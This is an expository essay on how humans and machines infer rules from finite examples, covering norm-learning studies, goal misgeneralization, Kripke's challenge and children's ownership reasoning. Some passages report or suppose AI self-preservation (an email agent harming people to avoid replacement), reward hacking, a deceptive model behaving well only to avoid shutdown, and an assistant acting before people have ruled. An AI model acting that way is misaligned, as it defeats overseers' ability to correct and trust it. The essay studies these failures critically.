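P(rule, given the examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples, given the rule)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A rule that conflicts with an example has its probability drop to zero. Rules that fit all the examples can still differ in probability, because some make those examples more likely than others do.

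Suppose the examples are random draws from the cases a rule covers. If the rule covers N cases, the probability of drawing any particular one is 1/N, and the probability of a particular series of n examples is (1/N)ⁿ. If n examples fit both a narrow rule and a wide one, they therefore favor the narrow rule by a factor of (N_wide/N_narrow)ⁿ. Psychologists call this the size principle. It matches the intuition that if a rule covered everyone, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all the known offenders to belong to one small group.

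Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the size principle to explain the fine distinctions people draw between rules. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether it also explains how people decide whom a rule covers. They showed 480 adults a cartoon island with about 100 inhabitants, divided in most conditions into two groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore an item of clothing, such as a ribbon. The researchers then played a video that picked out four wearers, all from the same group, with the words "This is against the rule." They varied that group's size.

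Participants then judged whether other wearers were breaking the rule, including a member of the other group and a visitor to the island called a "Zorg", a purple, spiky creature that had not appeared in any of the examples. The second column of the table gives the odds, under the size principle, that the rule covers only the group in the video rather than all the islanders. These odds assume that the learner starts with no preference between the two rules.

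| Group's share of the island | Odds for the narrow rule | Applied the rule to the other group | Applied the rule to the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | Even | 71% | 72% |

People's judgments changed in the direction the size principle predicts, but by much less than the odds justified. Even when the odds favored the narrow rule by 625 to 1, people extended the rule to the other group in more than a quarter of their judgments. Partington and colleagues' Bayesian analysis found that adults and children both favored wide rules more than an unbiased learner would. Of the 120 children they tested, those aged seven and eight took the size of the group into account, while those aged five and six tended to apply the rule to everybody. In an earlier meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational*,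 Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021) also concluded that children's inferences were either statistically appropriate or biased toward including everyone.

These results count against a common view in psychology that people automatically assume a group's rules apply only to its members. The two groups dressed the same way in every condition, so that assumption can't explain why the answers varied with group size.

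Participants in the first three conditions were fairly evenly divided about the visitor, who was a new kind of case. When the group in the video was small, participants applied the rule to the visitor more often than to the other islanders. They may have noticed that many of the other islanders wore ribbons but were not singled out in the video, whereas the visitor had only just arrived. The researchers counted neither answer as correct because the four examples did not determine the rule. The experiment therefore shows how people extend a rule to a new kind of individual, but not whether they do so correctly.

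An inductive bias can come from experience. Many rules forbid causing a harm but not allowing it to happen, and Nichols and colleagues found that people infer a rule of this type from a single example of someone breaking it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people need not be born with this tendency. Most of the rules they have learned are of this type, so they form what Goodman called an overhypothesis, a general belief about what rules are like. Similarly, a newcomer who had belonged to five workshops with registers could guess after one dispute that a sixth also goes by its register. The guess would be reasonable, but it would be wrong if the sixth followed the bringer rule.

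The size principle can mislead a learner that is wrong about where its examples came from. All 200 winners in the workshop were registered, had painted the tool and had brought it in, so the narrowest rule that fits requires all three. Suppose 5% of registered tools lack a painted name or came in with someone else. If the winners were a random sample of registered owners, the chance that all 200 would meet all three conditions would be 0.95²⁰⁰, and the size principle would favor the narrow rule over the register rule by more than 28,000 to 1. Under the narrow rule, nobody owns the plane that Ana sold to Ben, because neither meets all three conditions.

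Few members would accept that. The mistake is to treat the winners as a random sample of owners. Disputes arose for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the members then decided them. Either the register rule or the narrow rule, if in force, would have been certain to produce the verdicts the members gave in those disputes, so the verdicts don't favor either rule. On the island, by contrast, the examples came from the set of violations, as the size principle requires.

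### What a robot does when no rule applies

Researchers have also built machines that learn social rules, and each design includes assumptions that affect how the machine treats unfamiliar cases. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system for a robot that handles objects belonging to different people. The system learns rules that forbid an action under certain conditions, such as a rule against throwing away anything that somebody owns. The researchers supplied the terms for these conditions, including who owns an object, its color and the area it is in.

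They tested the system on a simulated table with 20 colored blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The system had to learn three rules from examples of what it could and couldn't do with particular blocks:

- It must not throw away a block that anyone owns.
- It must not pick up a block that belongs to the second person.
- It must not collect a red block.

When the system knew who owned each block and received permissions for all 20, the rules it learned classified 99.5% of actions correctly, averaged over 100 trials. Accuracy fell to 94.5% with permissions for half the blocks and to 78.7% with a quarter. Assuming everything was allowed would have given 58.3%. With few examples or uncertainty about the owners, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones. Tan and colleagues had expected this, because many rules fit a small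 set of examples.

The list of terms made the system's task much easier. Because the list already included "owned by", the system only had to learn which actions ownership affected, not that ownership mattered. The objects were also all blocks, so the experiment included nothing like a design file, to which terms for color and area would hardly apply.

The robot treats an action as allowed when none of its rules forbids it. The learner in Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* instead watches others who follow the norms and treats any action they don't take in a situation as forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary. If they all take the same action, it treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats each of them as permitted.

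Scheutz and Little tested this learner in a simulated supermarket. After 1,000 demonstrations of walking to the shopping baskets, it had found an "obligatory" move in 278 of the 349 positions where it had to choose one. Many of these moves were probably only efficient ways to reach the baskets. From two full shopping trips, it concluded that shoppers must take a basket, put food in it, pay and leave, although nobody has to buy food. They acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may only be the best one available, and that an unfamiliar situation does not necessarily involve a violation. Their method was safer than trial and error, because the learner broke no norms while it was learning, whereas a trial-and-error learner could commit more than 50 violations in a single early attempt.

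If Dana asked whether to sell copies of Chen's file, and neither machine had learned anything about files, the robot would allow the sale by default and the supermarket learner would forbid it. Both answers would come from the machines' designers, not from the community. People have defaults too. Nichols's *Rational rules* offers an account of how they learn a "principle of liberty", which says that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed. But a workshop whose members normally ask before doing anything new would have a different default, and a newcomer would have to learn that as well.

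### Assuming that everyone follows the same norms

An observer can learn norms faster by assuming that everyone it watches follows the same ones, because it can then combine evidence from all of them. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that make this assumption. The agents collect apples in a simulated world, where the apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. When an agent passes up apples it could easily have taken, an observer has some evidence that a norm forbids taking them.

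In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. One norm, for example, required agents in the cleaner's role to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms, and after 300 steps it had identified 83% of the norms in force on average. Earlier methods that learn habits through trial and error, without forming explicit rules, needed millions of steps.

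The newcomer also came to believe in many norms that did not exist. Only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, and this share had fallen from 47% a quarter of the way through as the newcomer saw more. For example, it concluded that agents were forbidden to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the others kept cleaning it. The newcomer also gave a probability of only about 40% to a real norm, which obliged farmers to pay the cleaner in apples, because farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed.

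Two assumptions helped the newcomer here: that the norms were shared, and that the list of 68 possible norms included all the real ones. The newcomer met no new kind of object or role. It would also have had trouble in a community with a dispute like the one between the workshop's payers and helpers.

In a further experiment, Oldenburg and Tan started three learners without any norms. Each assumed that the others were following shared norms and sometimes complied with norms that it only suspected. By acting on this assumption, they came to share a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Similarly, if there is no fact yet about who owns the design file, and several newcomers all guess that it is Chen's and act accordingly, their guess may become the workshop's convention.

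### Adding a few observations to practice

A learner that knows what people stand to gain can rule out many patterns of behavior. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combined such knowledge with a small record of what a group does. In self-play, a program practices a game against copies of itself until it reaches an equilibrium, but this may differ from the equilibrium of the people it will later interact with. For example, a self-driving car could learn in simulation never to crash and still drive on the wrong side of the road.

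Lerer and Peysakhovich used a traffic game in which ten agents move around a grid, gaining a point for reaching a goal and losing five for hitting one another. Across 20 separate training runs, self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained new agents by self-play while also rewarding them for matching a few recorded actions of an existing group. Twenty observations, two for each agent in the group, were enough to guide a new agent to the group's convention. Agents that imitated the 20 observations without self-play did not become competent drivers.

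Their second game had many more possible conventions. A speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Programs trained separately could not communicate with each other, but a program could learn an existing partner's language from a fairly small number of observations. In a stag hunt, self-play alone never led both players to take the risk of hunting together. Adding observations of players who did hunt often led the program to hunt too.

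The key assumption is that the existing group is already playing some equilibrium. In the traffic game, this leaves very little to learn, because one choice between left and right affects behavior all over the grid. The learner can therefore use a few observations in some places to infer what to do in places it has not observed. The method would help much less with unrelated situations, such as sharing tools and selling copies of Chen's file, since each could have its own equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their agents with new partners, but only in the same games the agents had trained on.

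### Language models and Kripke's challenge

Language models learn from enormous records of how people use words, so the sceptic's question about "plus" applies to them. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that success on a finite test, even one with unfamiliar examples, cannot show that a model has learned the intended rule. They propose testing whether a model can state a general rule and keep applying it as the cases get harder, and they tried this on ten openly available models from 2024 and 2025. These models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the researchers turned off the step-by-step reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models.

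In one test, a model read a school arithmetic problem about someone who produces 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. It had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply it to a second problem, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic pieces, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Across 214 such pairs, two of the models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B, scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second problem directly. When they had to use the formula they had written, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%.

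Larger numbers made the task much harder. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems, and it got 181 of them right with the ordinary numbers but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. The difficulty seems to be mostly with calculation, because the model did about as badly when it received the same large numbers and did not have to write a formula.

Another test gave models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers it got 39 sums right. It evidently found most of its correct answers some other way. Anyone who judged it only by its answers to the five-digit sums would have wrongly concluded that it was following the procedure. The workshop's observer runs the same risk, because he sees the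 members' verdicts but not how they reach them.

Barman and colleagues also trained models on addition and tested them on longer numbers. A small Qwen3 model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits got 76% of sums right within that range and none with 21 or more digits. When the researchers labeled each digit by position, so that the model could line up the columns, it got 92% right within the range, 73% with 21 or 22 digits and 34% with 23 or 24. They conclude that this inductive bias was mainly responsible for the model's success on longer numbers. Binary addition extended much further in He and Wu's machines, whose design suited the task better.

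Longer numbers are new cases of a familiar kind, and arithmetic determines the right answer to each in advance, which is why Barman and colleagues chose such tasks. They did not test anything like the design file, where the members may have to decide what the right answer is.

### What reprimands, reasons and stated rules add

The learners in several of these studies mostly watched people behave, but people in real communities also object, explain and give instructions. This can add a lot in the workshop example, where the 200 disputes left 64 possible ways to decide the six mixed situations, in which a claimant meets the conditions of only one or two of the register, name and bringer rules.

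Suppose Ana tries to take the plane home after selling it, and the members stop her and hand it to Ben. The observer learns that a person who is only registered can own a tool, and that a person who has only painted it and brought it in does not necessarily own it. This settles two of the six situations and leaves 16 possibilities. If the members add that Ben owns the plane because he is registered, and the observer takes this to mean that registration is always enough, that settles two more situations and leaves four possibilities. If the members state the whole rule, that a tool belongs to its registered owner and nobody else, only one possibility remains.

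A reprimand is useful partly because it distinguishes a rule from a habit. Oldenburg and Tan did not include punishment in their experiments, but they point out that it gives people evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply. If their newcomer had seen an agent move beside a very dirty river without anyone objecting, it would have had some reason to doubt that moving there was forbidden. But reprimands are rare where everyone complies, and people may also fail to object because they didn't notice a violation or didn't want a quarrel. A reprimand also doesn't reveal which feature of the act was wrong. When the video picked out Hibbles in hats, the rule could have been about hats, Hibbles or Hibbles in hats.

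A reason given with a prohibition can identify the relevant feature. Tan and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The remark conveys that the mug is Casey's and that this is why the robot must not pick it up. If it had heard only "Don't!", the robot might have concluded that the mug was fragile. Parents seem to give few such explanations. Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations that found young children rarely received explicit instruction about moral rules, and that the instruction they did receive was mostly "no!" or "don't!"

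Even explicit rules need interpretation, because people leave out conditions they think are obvious. Someone who tells a robot "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it. Tan and colleagues' system checks a stated rule against the examples it already has and adds conditions if the rule would forbid something people have allowed. This works only if the earlier examples include the exception. The system also relies on people telling the truth about what they own. In a demonstration, the robot refused to throw away an object it had classified as one person's, but threw it away once a second person claimed to be its only owner.

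Barman and colleagues also mention that a community continues to correct its members as new cases arise, while a model taking a test has only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". If the workshop's observer guesses aloud over lunch that Dana is allowed to sell copies of the file, Chen and the other members can object. Their objection would give the observer evidence about files that the 200 disputes did not contain, and the conversation might lead the members to decide the question for the first time.

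## Goal misgeneralization and where the parallel ends

When a newcomer at lunch guesses a rule wrong, someone soon objects. A trained machine may follow a wrong rule that happened to fit its training, and no one may object until the machine is already in use. AI researchers call one form of this problem goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

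In reinforcement learning, researchers train a system, called an agent, by rewarding it when it does what they want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) defines goal misgeneralization for such agents. Researchers train an agent on a reward R, the intended objective, and then change something about its surroundings. If the agent now earns little of R because it is capably pursuing some other reward R′, it has misgeneralized its goal.

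An agent can also fail by flailing about with no goal at all, so the definition needs a way to tell the two apart. Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the path τ that the agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × (weight of R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × (weight of d), summed over possible devices d

A device here is a way of acting that doesn't optimize anything. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and, on average, the first probability is larger than the second.

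In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extend the definition to systems that learn without rewards. They also require that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, so a robot that leaves a tool on the rack because it can't lift it hasn't misgeneralized its goal. They distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which all the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal, from specification gaming, in which the designers' feedback is wrong.

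### A moved coin and a misleading partner

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

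An agent that only runs right will hit many coins by accident, so its success rate can make it look better than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better if just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

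Shah and colleagues tested an agent that has to visit colored spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. The agent doesn't know the order at first, but in training it often had a partner that did, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and losing points, even though it could observe its own score. It ended well below zero, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1 point. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of skill.

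### What newer experiments add

Language models misgeneralize too. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples in which the model asks for the values of the unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then evaluates it. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When the researchers asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It behaved as though it had to ask at least one question before answering.

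Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a closer counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded fairly small open models for correct answers, which were always at option A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its rate of choosing A rose from 26% to 94%. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly resisted the shortcut.

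Models often worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5-3B did this on about 66% of the questions, compared with 6% after training with shuffled options. A simpler check, which only looked for the correct number in the model's reasoning, put the rates at 19% and zero. The habit also spread beyond mathematics. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was offered a harmful act or honest work, it chose the harmful act in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but the swap shows that position made the difference. Further training with shuffled options removed the habit from some models but not others.

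Researchers have also begun to predict which goal an agent will acquire. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Although the training did not determine how an agent should choose between two objects, the researchers could predict which one it would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs by giving each object a single score. Shape usually mattered more than color, and goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second.

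Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in one of their own mazes. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A learner's bias therefore depends on details of its design and training, so a finding about one learner may not hold for another. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) extends the question to language models by studying when training on some values affects behavior that expresses others.

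Designers can influence how a model generalizes from examples by explaining the reasons behind them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

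Li and colleagues then applied the method to models acting as a company's email agent, which could do something harmful to avoid being replaced. Training first on a document about the intended behavior and then on examples of it cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. When the document only listed rules, one model misused its own safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the rules reduced it to 2%.

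### The same four steps in the workshop

Suppose the workshop's members train a robot on the 200 disputes and let it hand out tools. Its camera picks out paint more easily than entries in a register, so it learns the name rule. The robot and the CoinRun agent go wrong in the same way:

| Step | CoinRun | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| A finite record | Levels with the coin at the right-hand end | 200 disputes in which register, paint and bringer agree |
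| Several rules that fit | Reach the coin, or reach the right-hand end | Register rule, name rule, bringer rule |
| A bias that picks one | Running right seems easier to learn | Paint is easier to detect |
| A case that separates them | The coin is somewhere else | Ana's plane, sold to Ben but not repainted |

The rival goals, running to the right-hand end and going by the paint, are both straight because neither needs an artificial exception like those in quus and grue.

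A machine can also follow the wrong rule when its record does distinguish the rules. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Its training rewards had distinguished the two goals, since it had earned points for apples and never for shields. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they didn't make this mistake. Similarly, the robot might give Ben's plane to Ana even if two or three of the 200 disputes had involved a sale.

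### When the intended goal runs out

CoinRun's designers want the agent to get the coin, so getting it is right in every new level, wherever the coin is. There may also be a right answer in the case of Ana's plane. If the members go by the register, or would all expect Ben to take the plane home, then a robot that gives it to Ana has misgeneralized.

Chen's design file is different. Both definitions compare what a system does with an intended goal, which Shah and colleagues represent by a scoring function. For ownership, that function could award a point for each verdict that matches the rule in force. If no rule in force covers files, the function is undefined for this file, so the robot can't misgeneralize by giving it to Chen or Dana.

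AI designers' intentions can have gaps as well. Langosco and colleagues say the agent that chose the yellow gem misgeneralized only if it was meant to collect lines and not gems. A designer who had thought only of yellow lines might have had no view about yellow gems or red lines. Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on people's preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* suggests asking whether the people who rated its answers would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the model misgeneralized; otherwise, their feedback was at fault. But the raters might have disagreed with one another, and one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that their ratings of such answers were inconsistent.

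AI companies' written descriptions of how their models should behave have similar gaps. Researchers at Anthropic used a list of 3,307 values to present models with trade-offs that these descriptions don't cover, and the models responded in many different ways. Where a description gives no guidance, two models can disagree without either having misread it.

### Three ways for an assistant to go wrong

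Suppose the members replace the robot with an AI assistant that controls the locks on the tool racks and manages the shared computer.

The assistant could give a wrong verdict on a case that the community regards as settled. For example, Ana asks for the plane, and the assistant opens the lock because the handle says "Ana", although everyone else knows that the plane is Ben's. This is goal misgeneralization as Langosco and Shah define it. The members can point to the register and the sale to show the mistake, and training on more disputes about sold tools would probably help.

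The assistant could also mistake its own way of extending an unsettled rule for the community's rule. Dana asks who owns the template for chair legs. The assistant finds Dana's name in the computer's list of files and replies that, under the workshop's rules, the file is Dana's. This is false, because the rules don't yet assign the file to anyone. Naming Chen would have been the same mistake. An exam that marks verdicts against an answer key can't detect it, because there is no correct owner to put in the key. The examiners would have to include cases they know are unsettled and check whether the assistant recognizes them as unsettled.

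Finally, the assistant could settle the matter in practice before anyone has ruled. At Dana's request, it puts the template in an online shop and sells a hundred copies. It may know that the question is open, and may even tell Dana so. By the next meeting, Dana has spent the money, and other members have started logging in under their own names before they save anything. A vote for Chen would now upset a lot of people. If the members give in and go by the computer's list from then on, anyone who checks the assistant's decision a year later will find that it matches the workshop's rule.

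Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned points by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As the agent became better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees in most of its simulated worlds. It learned to leave some standing only after a long period with almost no reward. The workshop's assistant can change which verdict is correct, whereas this agent changed how many trees there were, and chopping sustainably was the better policy all along.

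### Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible

The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses underdetermination to argue that nobody can reliably align AI with human values. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* gives his argument in a short form, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model can face endlessly many situations, and there are endlessly many functions it might have learned for dealing with them.
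2. Researchers can examine its behavior and its inner workings in only a tiny share of those situations.
3. Whatever they find will fit some functions that are aligned with human values and others that are not.
4. They therefore cannot know that a model is aligned until it is too late to prevent the harm.

His example compares "tell humans the truth" with a function that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. Both fit the same evidence up to that moment. The date has now passed, which rules out that particular function, but anyone can write another with a later date.

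The first three steps are sound and closely resemble the argument about the 200 disputes, but there is a problem with the fourth. Ben's behavior so far fits both "leave other people's tools alone" and "leave them alone until January 1, 2027, then take everything". The other members can't prove that Ben isn't following the second rule, but they still leave their tools on the racks overnight, and it would be odd to call them unreasonable. If knowledge requires excluding every function that fits, nobody knows that Ben is honest, or that a calculator will add correctly tomorrow.

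Arvan replies, in effect, that people rely on police, armies and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad, rather than on knowledge of one another's inner rules, and he thinks AI will need the same. But the underdetermination argument applies to deterrence too. A threat works only if whoever faces it continues to respond to threats as before, and the evidence for that is also finite.

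He also argues that misaligned functions so outnumber aligned ones that misalignment is always far more probable. This would follow if training gave every function equal weight. But a learner trained that way could never answer a new question, as the workshop's 1,024 extensions showed. Language models regularly answer new questions, so their training must favor some functions heavily. Whether it favors the aligned ones depends on the learner's biases, which can't be determined by counting functions.

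People have better grounds for trusting Ben than for trusting a new model because their brains and upbringings are similar to his, so they can expect him to find the same continuations natural. They know much less about how a model will generalize. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, some models learned to choose A while others trained on the same questions continued to solve the problems. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence about a model than similar behavior would be about a person. But researchers can study a model's biases directly, as Brown and Young did with agents in mazes. Changing the date given to a model, as in He and Wu's test, would also expose many simple functions like Arvan's.

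Arvan's argument is more worrying if the rival to the intended rule needs no arbitrary date, unlike the dated function. Shah and colleagues imagine two highly capable systems that behave identically in training. One does what its designers intended, while the other has a different goal and behaves well only because it knows that people would otherwise shut it down. The second system has a reason to change its behavior once nobody can stop it. More supervised tests would not distinguish the two, and Arvan is right that no safety test has given a model real power over humanity. Shah and colleagues suggest examining a model's internal computation to see whether it behaves well for good reasons, though they acknowledge that a deceptive model might also defeat such checks. Arvan objects that this evidence is finite too, but a new kind of finite evidence can rule out a rival that the old kind could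 not, as the workshop's minutes might.

### Working on shared practices

The philosophers Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya start from much the same problem as Arvan but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose remarks on following a rule inspired Kripke's sceptic. In their view, people also have an alignment problem with one another, because no instruction fully determines how to carry it out. People mostly follow instructions the same way because they share a culture, belong to the same groups and have had similar training. More precise instructions help, but programmers and mathematicians also interpret their formal languages through habits they picked up from colleagues.

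The two philosophers therefore propose to train machines more on how people follow rules in real settings, with data from varied groups, and to rely less on lists of exceptions and requirements. In one of their examples, a machine that has to pack as many oranges as possible into a space squeezes them flat. Its designers can forbid squeezing, but the machine may then find another method that nobody thought to forbid. Seo and Thorson make a similar point in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* with a story by the playwright Jean Kerr, who gave her sons a list of rules before a dinner party. The boys ate the daisies on the dining-room table because the list didn't mention them.

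The proposal addresses a weakness in Arvan's argument, because Ben's friends can predict him in large part because they share his training. Li and colleagues' experiments give the proposal some support, since models that had been given the reasons for a rule applied it to new cases more as their designers intended. But those designers had decided in advance what the reasons were. The proposal is most promising for cases like Ana's plane, where the members already agree in practice and the machine has only failed to learn what they do.

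Varied data helps less with hard cases. A machine that had absorbed everything the members do with tools might give weight to both the register and the bringer rule, as Chen and Dana do, and still have no answer about the file. Varied data can add to the difficulty if the groups who supply it follow different rules. Seo and Thorson argue that only a community can establish whether someone is following a rule properly, and that for ethical rules there may be no widely agreed community to consult. The workshop's members are better placed because, although they have no shared practice for files, they have brought disputes to a meeting since autumn 2026. A machine could learn that practice too.

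## Learning the signs of ownership and permission instead of the fact

A robot that hands out tools according to the paint on their handles has learned a surface marker, an observable sign that usually accompanies an institutional fact but does not constitute it. If the workshop's register determines who owns each tool, then a painted name, a place on someone's own hook, and daily use are markers of ownership, but they don't make anyone the owner.

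If a thief takes Gita's bicycle and paints their own name on the frame, the marker changes, but the bicycle is still Gita's. If Ana sells her plane to Ben and nobody repaints it, the owner changes and the marker stays the same. The marker can stop matching the owner because different events change them. Anyone can repaint a name, but ownership changes only through something the community recognizes, such as a sale or a gift.

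Whether a sign is only a marker depends on the rule in force. Under the name rule, the paint would constitute ownership, and the register would be only a marker, a handy list that might be out of date. An observer who doesn't know the rule can't tell by examining the signs which ones are markers. The examples below assume that the members go by the register.

### Why a perfect record doesn't help

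Suppose a learner scores each claimant to a tool by dividing its trust between the register and the paint:

score = w × r + (1 − w) × p

Here r is 1 if the register lists the claimant and 0 if it doesn't, p is defined the same way for the paint, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The claimant with the higher score gets the tool. In all 200 disputes r and p were equal, so the score equals r whatever w is. A learner that ignores the register (w = 0) and one that ignores the paint (w = 1) both get every dispute right, so the record gives neither a reason to adjust w.

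The dispute over Ana's plane would narrow the range of possible values for w. Ana scores 1 − w because her name is on the handle, and Ben scores w because he is listed in the register. If the members give the plane to Ben, w must be more than ½.

A learner may also consider rules that don't add up weights, such as a rule that the owner is whoever has two signs out of three. Three further disputes are enough to cover the six mixed situations that the 200 left open, if the two claimants in each divide the register entry, the paint and the bringing in between them:

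| What happened | One claimant | The other claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Ben buys Ana's plane and registers it but doesn't repaint it | Ben: registered | Ana: painted, brought it in |
| Hal carries in a vice for Gita, who registers and paints it | Gita: registered, painted | Hal: brought it in |
| Ben buys an old saw marked "Hal", brings it in and registers it | Ben: registered, brought it in | Hal: painted |

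If the registered person wins all three, the register rule is the only rule based on these three signs that still fits. But the name rule gets only two of the 203 disputes wrong, about 1%, so a learner that tolerates that much error could keep using it. Learners differ in how many such cases they need, though moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made a large difference.

Even the register can be just a sign of ownership. If the thief also writes a false entry for Gita's bicycle, the members will cross it out, because they only count entries made by someone entitled to make them. A learner that had never seen a forged entry would have no reason to check who wrote each one.

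### What children know about ownership

Children have to learn ownership from signs too. Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues point out in *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments* that nobody can see who owns an object, so people have to infer it.

One sign of ownership children use is who had the object first. *Determining who owns what* (Friedman and Neary, 2008) reports that if a boy plays with a ball and then a girl does, young children tend to judge that the ball is the boy's. They seem to do this from about the age of two. *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2021) found that Chinese children aged three to six also favored the first possessor in stories about someone discovering an unowned object.

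A child who relied only on first possession would give Ben's plane back to Ana. Children take longer to understand gifts and sales. Blake and Harris (2009) describe two of Friedman and Neary's experiments, in which three- and four-year-olds were unsure whether the giver or the recipient owned a toy given as a present. They were likely to choose the recipient if the toy was in a wrapped box. Blake and Harris suggest that this may not show an understanding of gifts, since children might think that a wrapped birthday present belongs to the recipient from the start. If so, the children would be using the wrapping as another sign of who owns the toy.

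Children seem to have similar trouble with sales. In other research that Blake and Harris review, only 65% of five-year-olds said someone could take home an object bought from a shopkeeper. *Exploring the first possessor bias in children* found that seven- and eight-year-olds still favored the first possessor after property had been transferred, while older children did not.

Children also learn from what people say. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* (2018) summarizes research showing that two-year-olds attribute a toy to the person who claims it, and three-year-olds can infer that a toy belongs to whoever gives others permission to play with it. By six, children can apply the same reasoning to intellectual property. A six-year-old who saw Dana ask Chen before copying the template might conclude that the template was Chen's. Giving permission is closely tied to ownership because, under the status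 rule, the owner may lend a tool or refuse to. But giving permission is only a sign of ownership, since people sometimes give permission for things that aren't theirs.

A study described in a University of Waterloo press release (2018) examined how children infer ownership from an object's location, which is a visible sign, and from what they know of its past. Children of all ages tested inferred that a person owned the objects in his yard but not those in his neighbor's, even when he was across the street visiting the neighbor. But when a dog had carried a ball into the yard, five-year-olds realized that it probably belonged to someone else.

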